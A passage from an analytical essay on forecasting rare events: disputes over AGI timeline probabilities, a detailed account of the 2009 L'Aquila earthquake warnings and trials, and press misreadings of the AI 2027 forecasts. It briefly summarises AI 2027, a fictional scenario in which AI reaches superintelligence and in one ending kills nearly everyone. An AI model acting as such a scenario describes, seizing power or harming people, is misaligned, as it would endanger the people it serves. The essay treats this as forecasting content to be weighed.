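The last way is to rely on judgement, but forecasters' judgements vary widely. In a tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

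Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show whom to believe about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they predict, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. An evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better record.

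This last argument hardly applies to AGI's date. Forecasters disagree about whether the chance of AGI within ten years is more like 10% or 60%. A few cases would be enough to tell those apart, but the first AGI will arrive only once. If an event with a true chance of 60% could be repeated, four trials would on average give odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the forecaster who said 60%.

The other arguments partly apply to dates. Davidson found reference classes for AGI, but they left a 24-fold gap between his highest and lowest reasonable estimates for the next ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions behind forecasts based on the brain's computing power far more tenuous than those behind asteroid estimates. They also suspect that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, which could make researchers' dates too early. But Todd found that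 researchers underestimated progress on recent benchmarks.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and would treat a good record on them as evidence of skill, but they worry about how the milestones are defined. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus had together put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought the definition so weak that the answer meant little for policy. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities still make forecasters accountable, because other people can track who predicts AI progress accurately.

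Narayanan and Kapoor also demand less justification when a policy's stakes are lower. A government that wants to ban a kind of AI because it thinks AGI is near owes the public a good explanation, but it can defend the cost of training a few hundred people to test AI systems even if its estimate is very rough. So they mostly object to using probabilities to support drastic measures.

### Ignorance as a reason to relax

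People sometimes go from "nobody knows" to "there is no need to worry". The economist Tyler Cowen came close to this in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post about catastrophe rather than dates. He pointed out that when printing and fossil fuel use began, nobody foresaw the changes they would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

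Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He says people made the same mistake about AI timelines for years, and that when nobody has any idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

To test Cowen's reasoning, Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody could say what would happen, but few people would conclude that they were safe. Someone might point out that no alien ship has ever killed humanity, but none has ever come. With AI, one person can point out that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture. Another can answer that each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it. Choosing between these comparisons takes as much argument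 as answering the original question.

Listing many possible outcomes doesn't help either. Alexander suggests that the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, but a hundred such stories would not reduce the chance of an attack to 1%, because the stories need not be equally likely. Likewise, in a wide forecast, AGI can be unlikely to arrive in any single year and still more likely than not to arrive within fifteen years.

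Alexander's reply convincingly answers Cowen's claim that the risk is just one more distant possibility, but it leaves out some of Cowen's other reasons for going ahead with AI. Cowen thought the unusual stability of recent decades was ending anyway, so refusing AI would not preserve it. He expected great benefits from AI, feared that China would take the lead if America waited, and supported AI safety work, some of which he had funded. These are reasons to compare a future with AI to other risky futures instead of to a safe present. But anyone making that comparison still needs some idea of how large the risks are.

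### Probabilities without frequencies

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten, defends giving numerical probabilities for events that happen only once. In his example, experts think people are unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. A space agency would want to know whether "unlikely" means 5% or 25%, since it might plan differently. A percentage also needn't imply more precision than the forecaster has. Studies have found that when superforecasters give a figure such as 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than to 20%.

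Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability, but they doubt that anyone has enough evidence for a useful one in this case. Alexander's examples of successful forecasting, such as predicting whether a president will be impeached, come from fields where forecasters can learn from frequent results. These examples show that forecasters can be good at estimating the probabilities of single events, but not that anyone is good at predicting when AGI will arrive.

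He also denies that a probability has to show how much the forecaster knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way. The number describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask the forecaster.

A coin known to be fair and a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another is still 50% for the fair coin but 92% for the other. Someone deciding whether to wait for more evidence about AGI needs to know which kind of 50% she has, because waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence could change her estimate.

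Alexander goes further and says that with no knowledge at all, the right probability for any statement is 50%. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode, answers his five arguments one by one and attacks this claim in particular. The claim can't be a general rule, for the reason Norton gave. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving before 2040 and a 50% chance of arriving before 2050, it would have no chance of arriving in the 2040s. Alexander's better point is that people usually object to 50% because they know something relevant, and they can use that knowledge to choose a number.

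### A set of probabilities instead of one

Instead of giving one probability or none, someone can hold a set of probabilities, one for each model or judgement she can't rule out, and decline to combine them. Philosophers call this imprecise probability. The lowest and highest values in the set are her lower and upper probabilities. If she takes seriously both the forecaster with a median of 4 years and the one with a median of 40, her lower and upper probabilities of AGI within ten years are 8% and 82%.

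A Bayesian might say to give each forecaster a weight and average their forecasts, as the San Francisco Bay working group did with its earthquake models. Defenders of imprecise probability answer that someone with no basis for the weights would be inventing them, as Japan's earthquake committee would have been if it had weighted its two ranges. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the theory of scoring rules assumes a forecaster's true belief is a single value, but that it tends to be a wide range.

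A set of probabilities can show which decisions depend on the disagreement. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if AGI arrives within ten years. On average, it is worth buying if the probability of AGI in that time is higher than C/L. With probabilities from 8% to 82%, the precaution is worth buying at every probability if C/L is 5% and at none if it is 90%. If C/L is 30%, the answer depends on which probability one uses. Someone who saw only the average, 45%, would buy the precaution in that case without knowing that one of the forecasters strongly disagrees.

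When buying the precaution is better under some probabilities in the set and worse under others, the planner needs another rule, and her decision depends on which rule she uses. She buys it if she guards against the worst case, but not if she acts only when buying is better under every probability in the set.

The second rule can also make her turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose she can pay $40 for a bet that returns $100 if AGI arrives within ten years, and another $40 for one that returns $100 if it doesn't. The first bet is worth between $8 and $82 to her and the second between $18 and $92, so she refuses both. Buying both would have cost $80 and returned $100 whether or not AGI arrived. Philosophers who think probabilities should be single numbers use cases like this to argue against using sets of probabilities. She can avoid the mistake by considering the bets together, since every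 probability in her set favours buying the pair. But institutions often make related decisions separately, in different departments and years.

Wide sets can also respond slowly to evidence. Suppose each distribution in the set assigns probability 1 to a particular constant hazard rate, from almost zero upwards. Years without AGI then change none of these rates, and the range stays as wide as it was. To narrow it, the forecaster has to discard distributions that fit the evidence badly, and decide how bad a fit justifies discarding one. Using a set therefore lets her avoid choosing a single starting probability, but she still has to choose which ones to include.

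### Scoring a wide forecast

If transformative AI arrives in 2050, Ord's 80% interval will have included that date, but so will almost any very wide interval. One result can't show whether a forecaster's 80% intervals are right 80% of the time.

One arrival is still enough to compare two forecasts by the probability each gave to the actual date. If AGI arrives 60 years from now, the forecaster with a 40-year median will have given that date 36 times as much probability as the one with a 4-year median. The average of their probabilities always gives the actual date at least half as much probability as the better forecast did. An outsider who doesn't know whom to trust can therefore use the average and lose at most a factor of two, while choosing the wrong forecaster could mean losing a factor of 36 or more. This is a good argument for a wide distribution even if nobody ever finds out whether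 it was well calibrated.

Years without AGI also provide some evidence. The first forecaster gives an 18% chance that AGI takes more than ten years, the second gives 92%, and their average is 55%. Ten years without AGI would therefore favour the second forecaster over the first by about five to one, but over the average by only 1.7 to one. Wide forecasts are hard to discredit quickly, and critics can reasonably complain that forecasters who make them take little risk. Those forecasters can respond by also predicting nearer events, such as benchmark scores and company revenue, where mistakes show up within a year or two.

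An AGI forecast needs a definition of AGI. The last of the nine predictions in the October 2026 edition of investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* was simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report didn't define AGI. The report had graded its ten predictions from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong, requiring a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. The AGI prediction states no conditions to check, so it will be harder to score than Ord's range of 3 to 100 years, though it looks far more precise.

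### The number inside a decision

Alexander complains that when Cowen calls extinction from AI a distant possibility, it isn't clear whether he means 33%, 5% or 1%. Someone who refuses to give a number still has to act, and others can often work out roughly what number would justify the action. An official who rejects a $1 billion precaution that would save $20 billion if AGI arrived within ten years is acting as though the chance of AGI by then were below 5%.

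The official may have other reasons for her decision. She may doubt that the precaution would work, lack the legal authority to pay for it, or expect to learn more by next year with little harm from waiting. Even if none of these applies, her decision shows only which side of 5% her probability is on, and she need not have a view on whether it is 1% or 4%.

Some critics of Bayesian reasoning want to choose actions without using probabilities. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* describes a method in which people propose actions and criticise them, spending more effort on more important decisions, until one action withstands criticism better than the rest. Much good policymaking works this way. But someone might criticise an expensive ten-year programme because AGI could arrive in three years, and the strength of that criticism depends on how likely that is. People can use the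 method without an exact probability, but they still need some sense of which dates are likely enough to matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor make policy recommendations without endorsing a probability. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible estimates and are useful even if the risk from AI is negligible. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. In a reader comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make things worse. Englander also asked whether governments should make sure that their policies help if the risk is high.

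A plan that suits AGI in forty years may be useless if AGI arrives in three. An official who adopts only that plan has made a judgement about how likely the earlier date is, even if she gives no number. She can at least say what probability of early arrival would change her mind, which gives her critics something definite to dispute.

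## What went wrong at L'Aquila

A low but rising probability is hard to explain to the public, whether it concerns AGI or an earthquake. In the spring of 2009, hundreds of small tremors near the Italian city of L'Aquila made a large earthquake much more likely than usual, though still improbable. An official told residents there was no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people, and a court later convicted seven men of manslaughter. Seismologists, judges and victims' families have disagreed since about what, if anything, the seven did wrong.

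### Three months of tremors

L'Aquila lies in the central Apennines, in a zone that Italy's 2004 hazard map ranked among the most dangerous in the country. In January 2009 the number of small earthquakes there began to rise. Physics World reported that most of the early ones were no larger than about magnitude 2.5, but people felt many of them and some schools evacuated their pupils. Seismologists call this kind of activity a swarm if no single earthquake stands out.

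In February Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a physics laboratory near the city, began predicting earthquakes. He measured radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, with detectors he had designed himself. The media reported his predictions widely, and some people left their towns because of them. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the report of an international commission set up after the disaster, lists at least two false alarms, on 17 February and 30 March. The commission interviewed Giuliani and found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake.

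Government scientists responded that nobody had a validated way to predict earthquakes, that swarms were common in that part of Italy, and that the probability of a much larger earthquake remained small. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, by the commission's chair, Thomas Jordan (2013), calls these assurances technically correct but says they did not end public concern. On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 tremor, the strongest so far, shook the city.

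### The meeting of 31 March

Guido Bertolaso, then head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, sent the department's scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, to meet in L'Aquila the next day. A wiretap recorded him telling a local official that the experts were coming because "we want to reassure the public" and that the meeting would be "more of a media operation". He told the official they would say that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because the tremors would release energy and prevent a damaging earthquake.

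His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, made the same argument at a press conference before the meeting started. De Bernardinis was neither a seismologist nor a member of the Major Risks Commission. He said that according to the scientific community there was "no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy", and that the situation looked favourable.

The argument is wrong. Each one-point increase in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it takes roughly 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much as one of magnitude 6.3. A hundred of them would release less than 4% of that energy, and the swarm had so far produced only one. Small earthquakes also tend to trigger others, so a swarm is a reason to expect more earthquakes, including large ones.

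The experts' own conclusions were more careful. *New challenges for seismology and decision makers after L'Aquila trial* (Marzocchi, 2013) lists the three main ones from the minutes: nobody can predict earthquakes with certainty, the L'Aquila region has the highest seismic hazard in Italy, and a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term. Someone who heard all three would at least have known the city was dangerous. But the department released the minutes only after the earthquake.

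Grandori and Guagenti (2009), in *Prevedere i terremoti*, quote parts of the discussion, in which nobody gave a probability of a large earthquake. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, asked whether swarms had come before large earthquakes in the past. Claudio Eva replied that there were few past cases and that recent swarms had ended harmlessly. Enzo Boschi thought a repeat of the great earthquake of 1703 improbable, though he could not completely rule it out. Giulio Selvaggi said that small shocks had preceded some recent earthquakes by days or weeks, but that many other sequences had led to nothing.

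Barberi then summed up. In Jordan and colleagues' English version, he saw no reason to consider a series of small earthquakes a "sure precursor" of a strong one, but the Italian sentence that Grandori and Guagenti quote has no word for "sure". The statement is correct with that word, but without it is hard to reconcile with what Selvaggi had just told the meeting.

The tremors continued into April. Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 tremor shook the city. People in that part of Italy customarily spend the night outdoors after a strong shock, and Vincenzo Vittorini discussed going out with his wife and their terrified nine-year-old daughter. He remembered authorities saying that each shock made a major earthquake less likely, and he persuaded his family to stay in their apartment. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought the building down, killing his wife, his daughter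 and five other people. Across the area, the earthquake injured at least 1,500 people and forced more than 65,000 from their homes.

### The numbers the public did not get

Jordan estimates that the swarm had raised the short-term probability of a large earthquake to perhaps 100 times the long-term average, a ratio called the probability gain. He also says that a false alarm was more than 100 times as probable as a missed earthquake. Both can be true because the long-term probability is so small.

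Let P be the probability of a large earthquake in the coming week. If officials raise an alarm, it will be false with probability 1 − P. If they don't, they will miss an earthquake with probability P. A false alarm is therefore more probable than a miss by a factor of:

(1 − P) / P

Suppose the long-term average probability is 1 in 10,000 per week. A hundredfold gain raises P to 1%, and the factor is 99. An alarm at that level would still be false 99 times out of 100.

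Grandori and Guagenti reached a similar figure from past earthquakes. In the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, a violent earthquake followed about 2 in every 100 tremors of the kind that shook L'Aquila on 30 March. Studies of two other Italian regions and southern California gave similar results, so Grandori and Guagenti took 2% as a first approximation for L'Aquila. This is about 100 times the probability for an ordinary week in Garfagnana. About half of strong earthquakes come without such a tremor. An authority that raised an alarm after every one of these tremors would therefore raise 98 false alarms and miss two earthquakes for every two correct alarms.

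Their calculations also show why a second warning sign, such as radon, was so appealing. If two signs each give a 2% chance of an earthquake, and are linked only through the earthquakes they precede, seeing both can raise the chance to 62.5%, because each sign multiplies the odds by about 80. But this works only if researchers know how often each sign appears when no earthquake follows. Jordan and colleagues point out that researchers had never measured this for many proposed signs, and the international commission found no convincing evidence of a reliable sign before the L'Aquila earthquake.

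*Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (Gulia, Tormann and colleagues, 2016) later calculated what several models would have shown just before the main earthquake.

| Method | Chance of magnitude 6.3 or more in one day | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | 0.002% | 1 |
| Two versions of the standard clustering model | 0.005% and 0.01% | 2.5 and 5 |
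| Number of recent earthquakes | 0.01% | 5 |
| Number and sizes of recent earthquakes | 0.45% | 225 |

The last method gives a much higher figure because the mix of earthquake sizes had changed. Before 2009 the area followed the usual pattern, with about 100 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more for each of magnitude 6 or more. In the last week before the main earthquake, the mix implied only about 21. Rock samples in laboratories show a similar shift as they near breaking. But Gulia and colleagues applied the method to L'Aquila knowing what had happened, and in earlier, quieter years its estimates had varied about tenfold in either direction.

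The hundredfold gain is therefore one estimate in a range from 2.5 to 225. Some of the tremors behind these figures came after the experts had met. All the estimates imply that a large earthquake was unlikely, since even 0.45% a day adds up to only about 3% over a week. On 31 March the experts could honestly have told residents that the danger was well above normal, that they couldn't say exactly how far above, and that the swarm would most probably end without a large earthquake.

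### Answering yes or no

Jordan and colleagues define a prediction as a definite statement that an earthquake of a certain size will or will not happen in a particular place and period. A forecast gives a probability instead. They call a prediction of no earthquake an anti-alarm.

After Giuliani's predictions, residents wanted to know whether a large earthquake was coming. The scientists could properly reply that he had no sound basis for predicting one. Many residents took this, together with De Bernardinis's statement, as an assurance that no large earthquake would come. Jordan says the authorities were "snookered" into answering a yes-or-no question and gave what sounded like an anti-alarm. The judge at the trial later observed that if nobody can predict earthquakes, nobody can predict that one won't happen. Rejecting Giuliani's method should therefore have left people's estimate of the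 danger where it was before he spoke.

A yes-or-no answer also hides changes in the danger. An expert who has to say whether an earthquake will happen tomorrow should say no if the probability is 0.002%, and still say no if it rises to 0.45%. Residents would not learn that the probability had increased more than 200-fold.

Scientists in California had faced a similar situation a week earlier. On 24 March 2009 a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near Bombay Beach, during a swarm at the southern end of the San Andreas fault. A state council of experts held a conference call within four hours and told California's emergency agency that the probability of a major earthquake over the next several days might have risen to between 1% and 5%, and would then fall rapidly. A probability in that range was about 100 to 500 times the usual level.

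No large earthquake followed, and the council had nothing to retract. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that its procedure was far from ideal. The statement took a full day to reach the agency's local offices, and the state issued no formal advisory to the public. But council members could give a range and a time limit to anyone who asked.

### Seven convictions and six acquittals

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts who had attended the meeting: Barberi, Boschi, Selvaggi, Eva, Gian Michele Calvi and Mauro Dolce (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012). Scientific societies in several countries protested that Italy was putting scientists on trial for failing to predict an earthquake. On 22 October 2012 the judge, who sat without a jury, convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

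Scotti explains in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* that the judge accepted nobody could have predicted the earthquake. The offence was assessing the risk carelessly and leaving residents confident that no strong earthquake was coming. Some of the experts' remarks did sound very confident. According to the minutes, they considered it extremely unlikely that the earthquakes in the sequence would get stronger.

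The law added to the confusion by making the Major Risks Commission responsible for "prediction", which it defined as identifying the causes of disasters, the risks and the areas exposed. The experts could therefore fail in a duty of prediction even though the earthquake was unpredictable. Lawmakers changed the definition in May 2012, during the trial. Scotti thinks the new version probably would not have supported a manslaughter conviction.

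On 10 November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld his conviction and made the acquittals final on 20 November 2015, ruling that no crime had taken place in the experts' case, according to INGV, the national geophysics institute. Amato (2025), in *Collection of writings on the L'Aquila trial and subsequent reflections*, notes that De Bernardinis's sentence was suspended and describes the trial as the culmination of a chain of reactions to the earthquake. Blitz Quotidiano reported in *L'Aquila, Protezione Civile a terremotati* that after the appeal the state wrote to victims' families, asking them to return provisional compensation they had received after the first verdict.

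The courts ultimately distinguished between De Bernardinis, who said something false, and the experts, whose conclusions were incomplete. That seems a fair line for criminal guilt. But advisers can serve the public badly without committing a crime. Jordan, who saw no merit in the prosecution, still thought the failure to highlight the increased danger might be regrettable.

### Whether reassurance kept people indoors

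To convict anyone of manslaughter, the judge in 2012 had to find that the reassurance had led people to stay at home. Scotti describes how the judge examined this victim by victim, mainly through the testimony of relatives and friends. The judge considered how each victim had reacted to earlier tremors, whether they knew what the experts had concluded on 31 March, and whether they behaved differently afterwards. The case was strongest for people who had always gone outside after a shock and stopped doing so once they heard the conclusions.

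The judge left out victims who had stayed home for other reasons and those whom better information could not have saved. One elderly woman was too frail to spend long nights outdoors. She slept near her front door so she could leave quickly, but her roof collapsed before she could get out.

These exclusions show that the judge did not simply assume that reassurance had caused every death. A change of habit after a known date is better evidence than a general impression, and Vittorini also remembered the specific false claim that persuaded him. But the witnesses were grieving and knew the outcome, which can change what people remember. The judge also looked only at people who had died or been injured. Anyone who heard the reassurance and slept outside anyway was probably unhurt, and so not among them. After three months of harmless tremors, some people may have stopped going outside whatever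 officials said. The evidence makes it very likely that reassurance kept some families indoors, but it can't show how many.

Civil courts have reached conflicting conclusions. In October 2022 a judge ruled on a claim by relatives of some of the 24 people who died in one city-centre building. The judge assigned 40% of the blame to the builder, 15% to each of two ministries and 30% to the victims, for staying inside after tremors at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. Maria Grazia Piccinini, a lawyer whose daughter died in the earthquake, asked how a court could say this "when everyone remembers the reassurances" (ANSA, *Shock after L'Aquila quake civil ruling 'blames victims'*, 2022).

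In another case, a court ruled in 2022 that the prime minister's office, which oversees the Civil Protection Department, was not to blame for the deaths of seven students. An appeal court upheld this in 2024 and told the families to pay about €14,000 in legal costs, citing the students' imprudence, according to ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024). In a passage quoted in L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024), the judges found that the evidence had disproved, or at least not confirmed, the claim that the experts set out to reassure the public. They made an exception for De Bernardinis and added that he contributed nothing scientific to the meeting.

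But the civil court in L'Aquila has also ordered the prime minister's office to pay €8 million to 30 other plaintiffs. In that case, reported in L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*, the court held that De Bernardinis's words had led people to stay home instead of sheltering outside. It also considered whether the plaintiffs, who had not taken part in the criminal trial, had proved this in their own cases.

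The rulings differ partly because the cases involved different victims and defendants. The case about the building, for example, mainly concerned bad construction and poor oversight. Even so, a judge who blames people for staying indoors assumes that they should have taken the tremors as a warning, even though De Bernardinis had told them that the tremors were a good sign.

### Communication, prediction or politics

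Jordan describes L'Aquila mainly as a failure of communication by an advisory system under stress. Giuliani's predictions distracted the authorities, who neither emphasised the increased danger nor gave people practical advice on preparing for an earthquake.

Maria Brumm disagrees in her blog post *Why the L'Aquila Case is NOT about Risk Communication*, written after the first verdict. She argues that the case really was about prediction. Anyone willing to live in L'Aquila already accepts some risk of dying in an earthquake, and a swarm adds too little risk to justify sleeping outside. Even with perfect communication, residents would therefore have made the same decision and still have died. In her view, the court punished the scientists because the reasonable choice turned out badly.

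The numbers support her for a typical resident. The earthquake killed 309 people in an area where more than 65,000 lost their homes, at least temporarily, so fewer than 1 in 200 of those affected died. At the highest daily estimate, 0.45%, the risk of dying on any one night was about 1 in 47,000, and at 0.01% it was about 1 in 2 million. The risk for people sleeping indoors was somewhat higher than this, because some residents slept outside that night, which reduced the number of deaths.

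But some residents faced more risk than others. In a building so weak that an earthquake would kill half the people inside, the same estimates put the risk of dying at 1 in 440 and 1 in 20,000 a night. Dolce had told the meeting that the tremors had already damaged some buildings. *Are short-term evacuations warranted?* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) found that evacuation is rarely worth its cost and recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. Using the higher estimate that takes account of earthquake sizes, Gulia and colleagues found that a short evacuation could have been justified, though only in hindsight.

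Brumm also treats sleeping outside as if it were as drastic as evacuating a city. For a healthy family with a car, it means an uncomfortable night. Many people in Garfagnana slept outside in September 1920 after feeling a strong shock. The next day a magnitude 6.4 earthquake destroyed more than 100 buildings but killed relatively few people, mainly because so many had spent the night outdoors. In January 1985 the authorities put the same area on alert after a magnitude 4.2 tremor, and no large earthquake followed.

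Grandori and Guagenti thought a false alert at L'Aquila would have added almost no burden, because residents were already anxious and the tremors had already disrupted their lives. Officials could have calmly explained the temporary increase in risk, chosen assembly points, planned how to move hospital patients and disabled people, and perhaps advised people to leave damaged houses. That estimate seems too optimistic for a whole city, but most of these steps take little money or effort. Grandori and Guagenti considered the decision not to declare an alert legitimate, though open to criticism. They found it inexplicable that the authorities also discouraged the precautions many residents were taking on their own. This answers Brumm well, because officials could have avoided talking people out of sleeping outside without telling everyone to do it.

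Politics also played a large part. Bertolaso decided on the message before the experts met, and both he and De Bernardinis presented the false claim about energy as the scientists' view. The experts' remarks that Grandori and Guagenti quote from the minutes do not support it. Better training in explaining risk would not have stopped the department from using its advisers this way. The experts could still have contradicted De Bernardinis in public, and any who knew what he had said and stayed silent share some responsibility for what residents believed.

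### Regular bulletins and separate roles

Two weeks after the earthquake, the Italian government authorised an international commission on earthquake forecasting. Bertolaso appointed its ten members, who came from nine countries, and asked them about the science of forecasting and how civil protection should use it. Jordan and colleagues recommend "operational earthquake forecasting", which means continually updating official information about the chance of damaging earthquakes and giving it to the public.

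On communication, they mainly recommend that the Civil Protection Department give the public earthquake probabilities at all times, including when the danger is low. People who have seen the probability for an ordinary week can tell when a later one is unusually high but still small. Jordan adds that agencies should not introduce new kinds of information during a crisis. Regular bulletins also make people less likely to turn to amateurs like Giuliani, whose predictions gained attention partly because official sources offered so little information.

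Jordan's other main lesson is that scientific advisers and decision makers should have separate jobs. Advisers estimate how likely an earthquake is, and officials weigh the cost of precautions against the danger. At L'Aquila, the Major Risks Commission's role was unclear. It was legally an advisory body, but Grandori and Guagenti treat it as the body that in practice decided whether to declare an alert. Stating the danger as a probability, such as "1% this week", helps to keep the jobs separate because advisers who say "no danger" are in effect making the officials' decision. Japan's earthquake committee also mixed the two jobs when it advised officials to stress the higher of its two ranges for the Nankai Trough as a precaution.

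The international commission also wanted an independent panel to evaluate forecasting methods, continuous tests of every model against new earthquakes, and rules agreed in advance for what to do at different probabilities. The panel would report directly to the head of the Civil Protection Department. Bertolaso held that post at the time of the L'Aquila earthquake, so the panel alone would not have stopped him from planning a reassuring message. Bulletins sent straight to the public would have made this much harder, because residents could have compared his message with the published probability.

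Jordan and colleagues are cautious about what short-term forecasts can achieve. The probability of a large earthquake typically stays below 1% a day even when the gain is high, and nobody had convincingly shown that such forecasts add much to long-term ones. They consider the most effective protection to be strict building codes and the strengthening of old buildings, which work whether or not an earthquake is predicted.

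### Forecasts the public cannot see

Italy's geophysics institute built much of the forecasting system that the international commission had asked for. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) describes the result, which has run in real time since the start of 2013. Every midnight, and after every earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more, the system combines three types of clustering model to calculate the probability of earthquakes over the next week in each of 8,993 small areas.

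Spassiani and colleagues compared the system's forecasts with the 172 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more that struck the forecast area up to May 2020. The system predicted too few, mainly during a strong sequence that began in central Italy in August 2016. Just after a large earthquake, instruments miss many of the smaller ones that the models need as input. When the team left out the day after each of the six largest earthquakes, the shortfall was much smaller. Marzocchi (2017), in *Progresses and challenges for Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy*, reports that the system still forecast the largest earthquakes in that sequence reliably. Earthquakes as large as the one at L'Aquila are rare, so these results are much better evidence of how well the system forecasts moderate earthquakes than of how well it forecasts large ones.

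As of 2023, the public could not see the forecasts. Since 2015 the Major Risks Commission has received a report every four months, and daily reports during important earthquake sequences. The Civil Protection Department's web page *Seismic risk. Activities* says the only possible forecast is a statistical one based on past earthquakes, which shows where a large earthquake is most likely but not exactly when. This is accurate, but it describes the long-term hazard map much better than the weekly probabilities.

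The institute and the authorities have discussed opening the system to the public. Spassiani and colleagues say the main obstacle is that Italian law is unclear about the responsibilities of scientists who provide such information, which has worried them since the L'Aquila trial.

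## How AI forecasts are stated and misread

Unlike Italy's earthquake forecasters, AI forecasters publish detailed probabilities, often with interactive graphs, but many people still take the forecast to be a single year. The clearest case is a scenario with the year in its title.

### A year in the title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story about the next few years of AI, in which AI takes over most coding at a fictional company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by December. In one ending AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other the company slows down and people survive. The foreword describes the story as one of many possible futures, but also as the authors' best guess, with predictive accuracy as the goal.

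When *AI 2027* was published, its team thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began the first draft in January 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. They kept the year because changing it would have meant rewriting much of the story, as Lifland explained in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, and because the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to the foreword to explain that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

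By then the scenario had reached a very large audience, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland told AXRP that the title had helped draw more attention to the date than the team expected. He thought many readers had rightly learned that AGI could come soon, while others fixated on exactly 2027 or were annoyed that it wasn't the team's median forecast. The team had written two endings partly to avoid seeming overconfident, but both branch from the same events in 2027, so they didn't show uncertainty about the date.

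### The forecast "pushed back" to 2034

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario. He said his group's timelines had already extended past 2027 when it published the scenario, and were now a bit longer still, at "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". A month later the group released a new version of its forecasting model, and journalists reported that the group had delayed the end of the world.

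News reports disagreed on the new date. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave 2030. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay to a "doom timeline", and a summary in The Independent put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence some time later. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* put superintelligence closer to 2034. It also reported that Kokotajlo had described 2027 as "only a central estimate" at publication, but he had written that his group's timelines were already longer than that.

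The 2034 date therefore refers to superintelligence, which the group defines much more strictly than AGI. At virtually all cognitive tasks, a superintelligence must beat the best humans by twice as much as the best humans beat the median professional. The date probably came from the model's website, which at the time defaulted to results based on Lifland's inputs. In its January 2026 clarification, the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had presented those results as Kokotajlo's view.

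The same four newspapers had also compared the group's old most likely year with the new model's output at median settings. Such a comparison can show an apparent delay even when nobody has changed their mind. If a forecaster's median wait is ten years and her forecast follows the lognormal curve described at the start, her most likely wait (the mode) is 3.7 years. Anyone who reported first her mode and then her median would announce a delay of more than six years.

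The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's results first. It also wrote to the publications, but only one replied, and that one denied making a mistake.

A fair comparison uses the same statistic for the same person and milestone. The table gives each forecaster's median forecast for AGI under the group's stricter definition. Entries from before 2025 are rougher because some come from statements about slightly different milestones.

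| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
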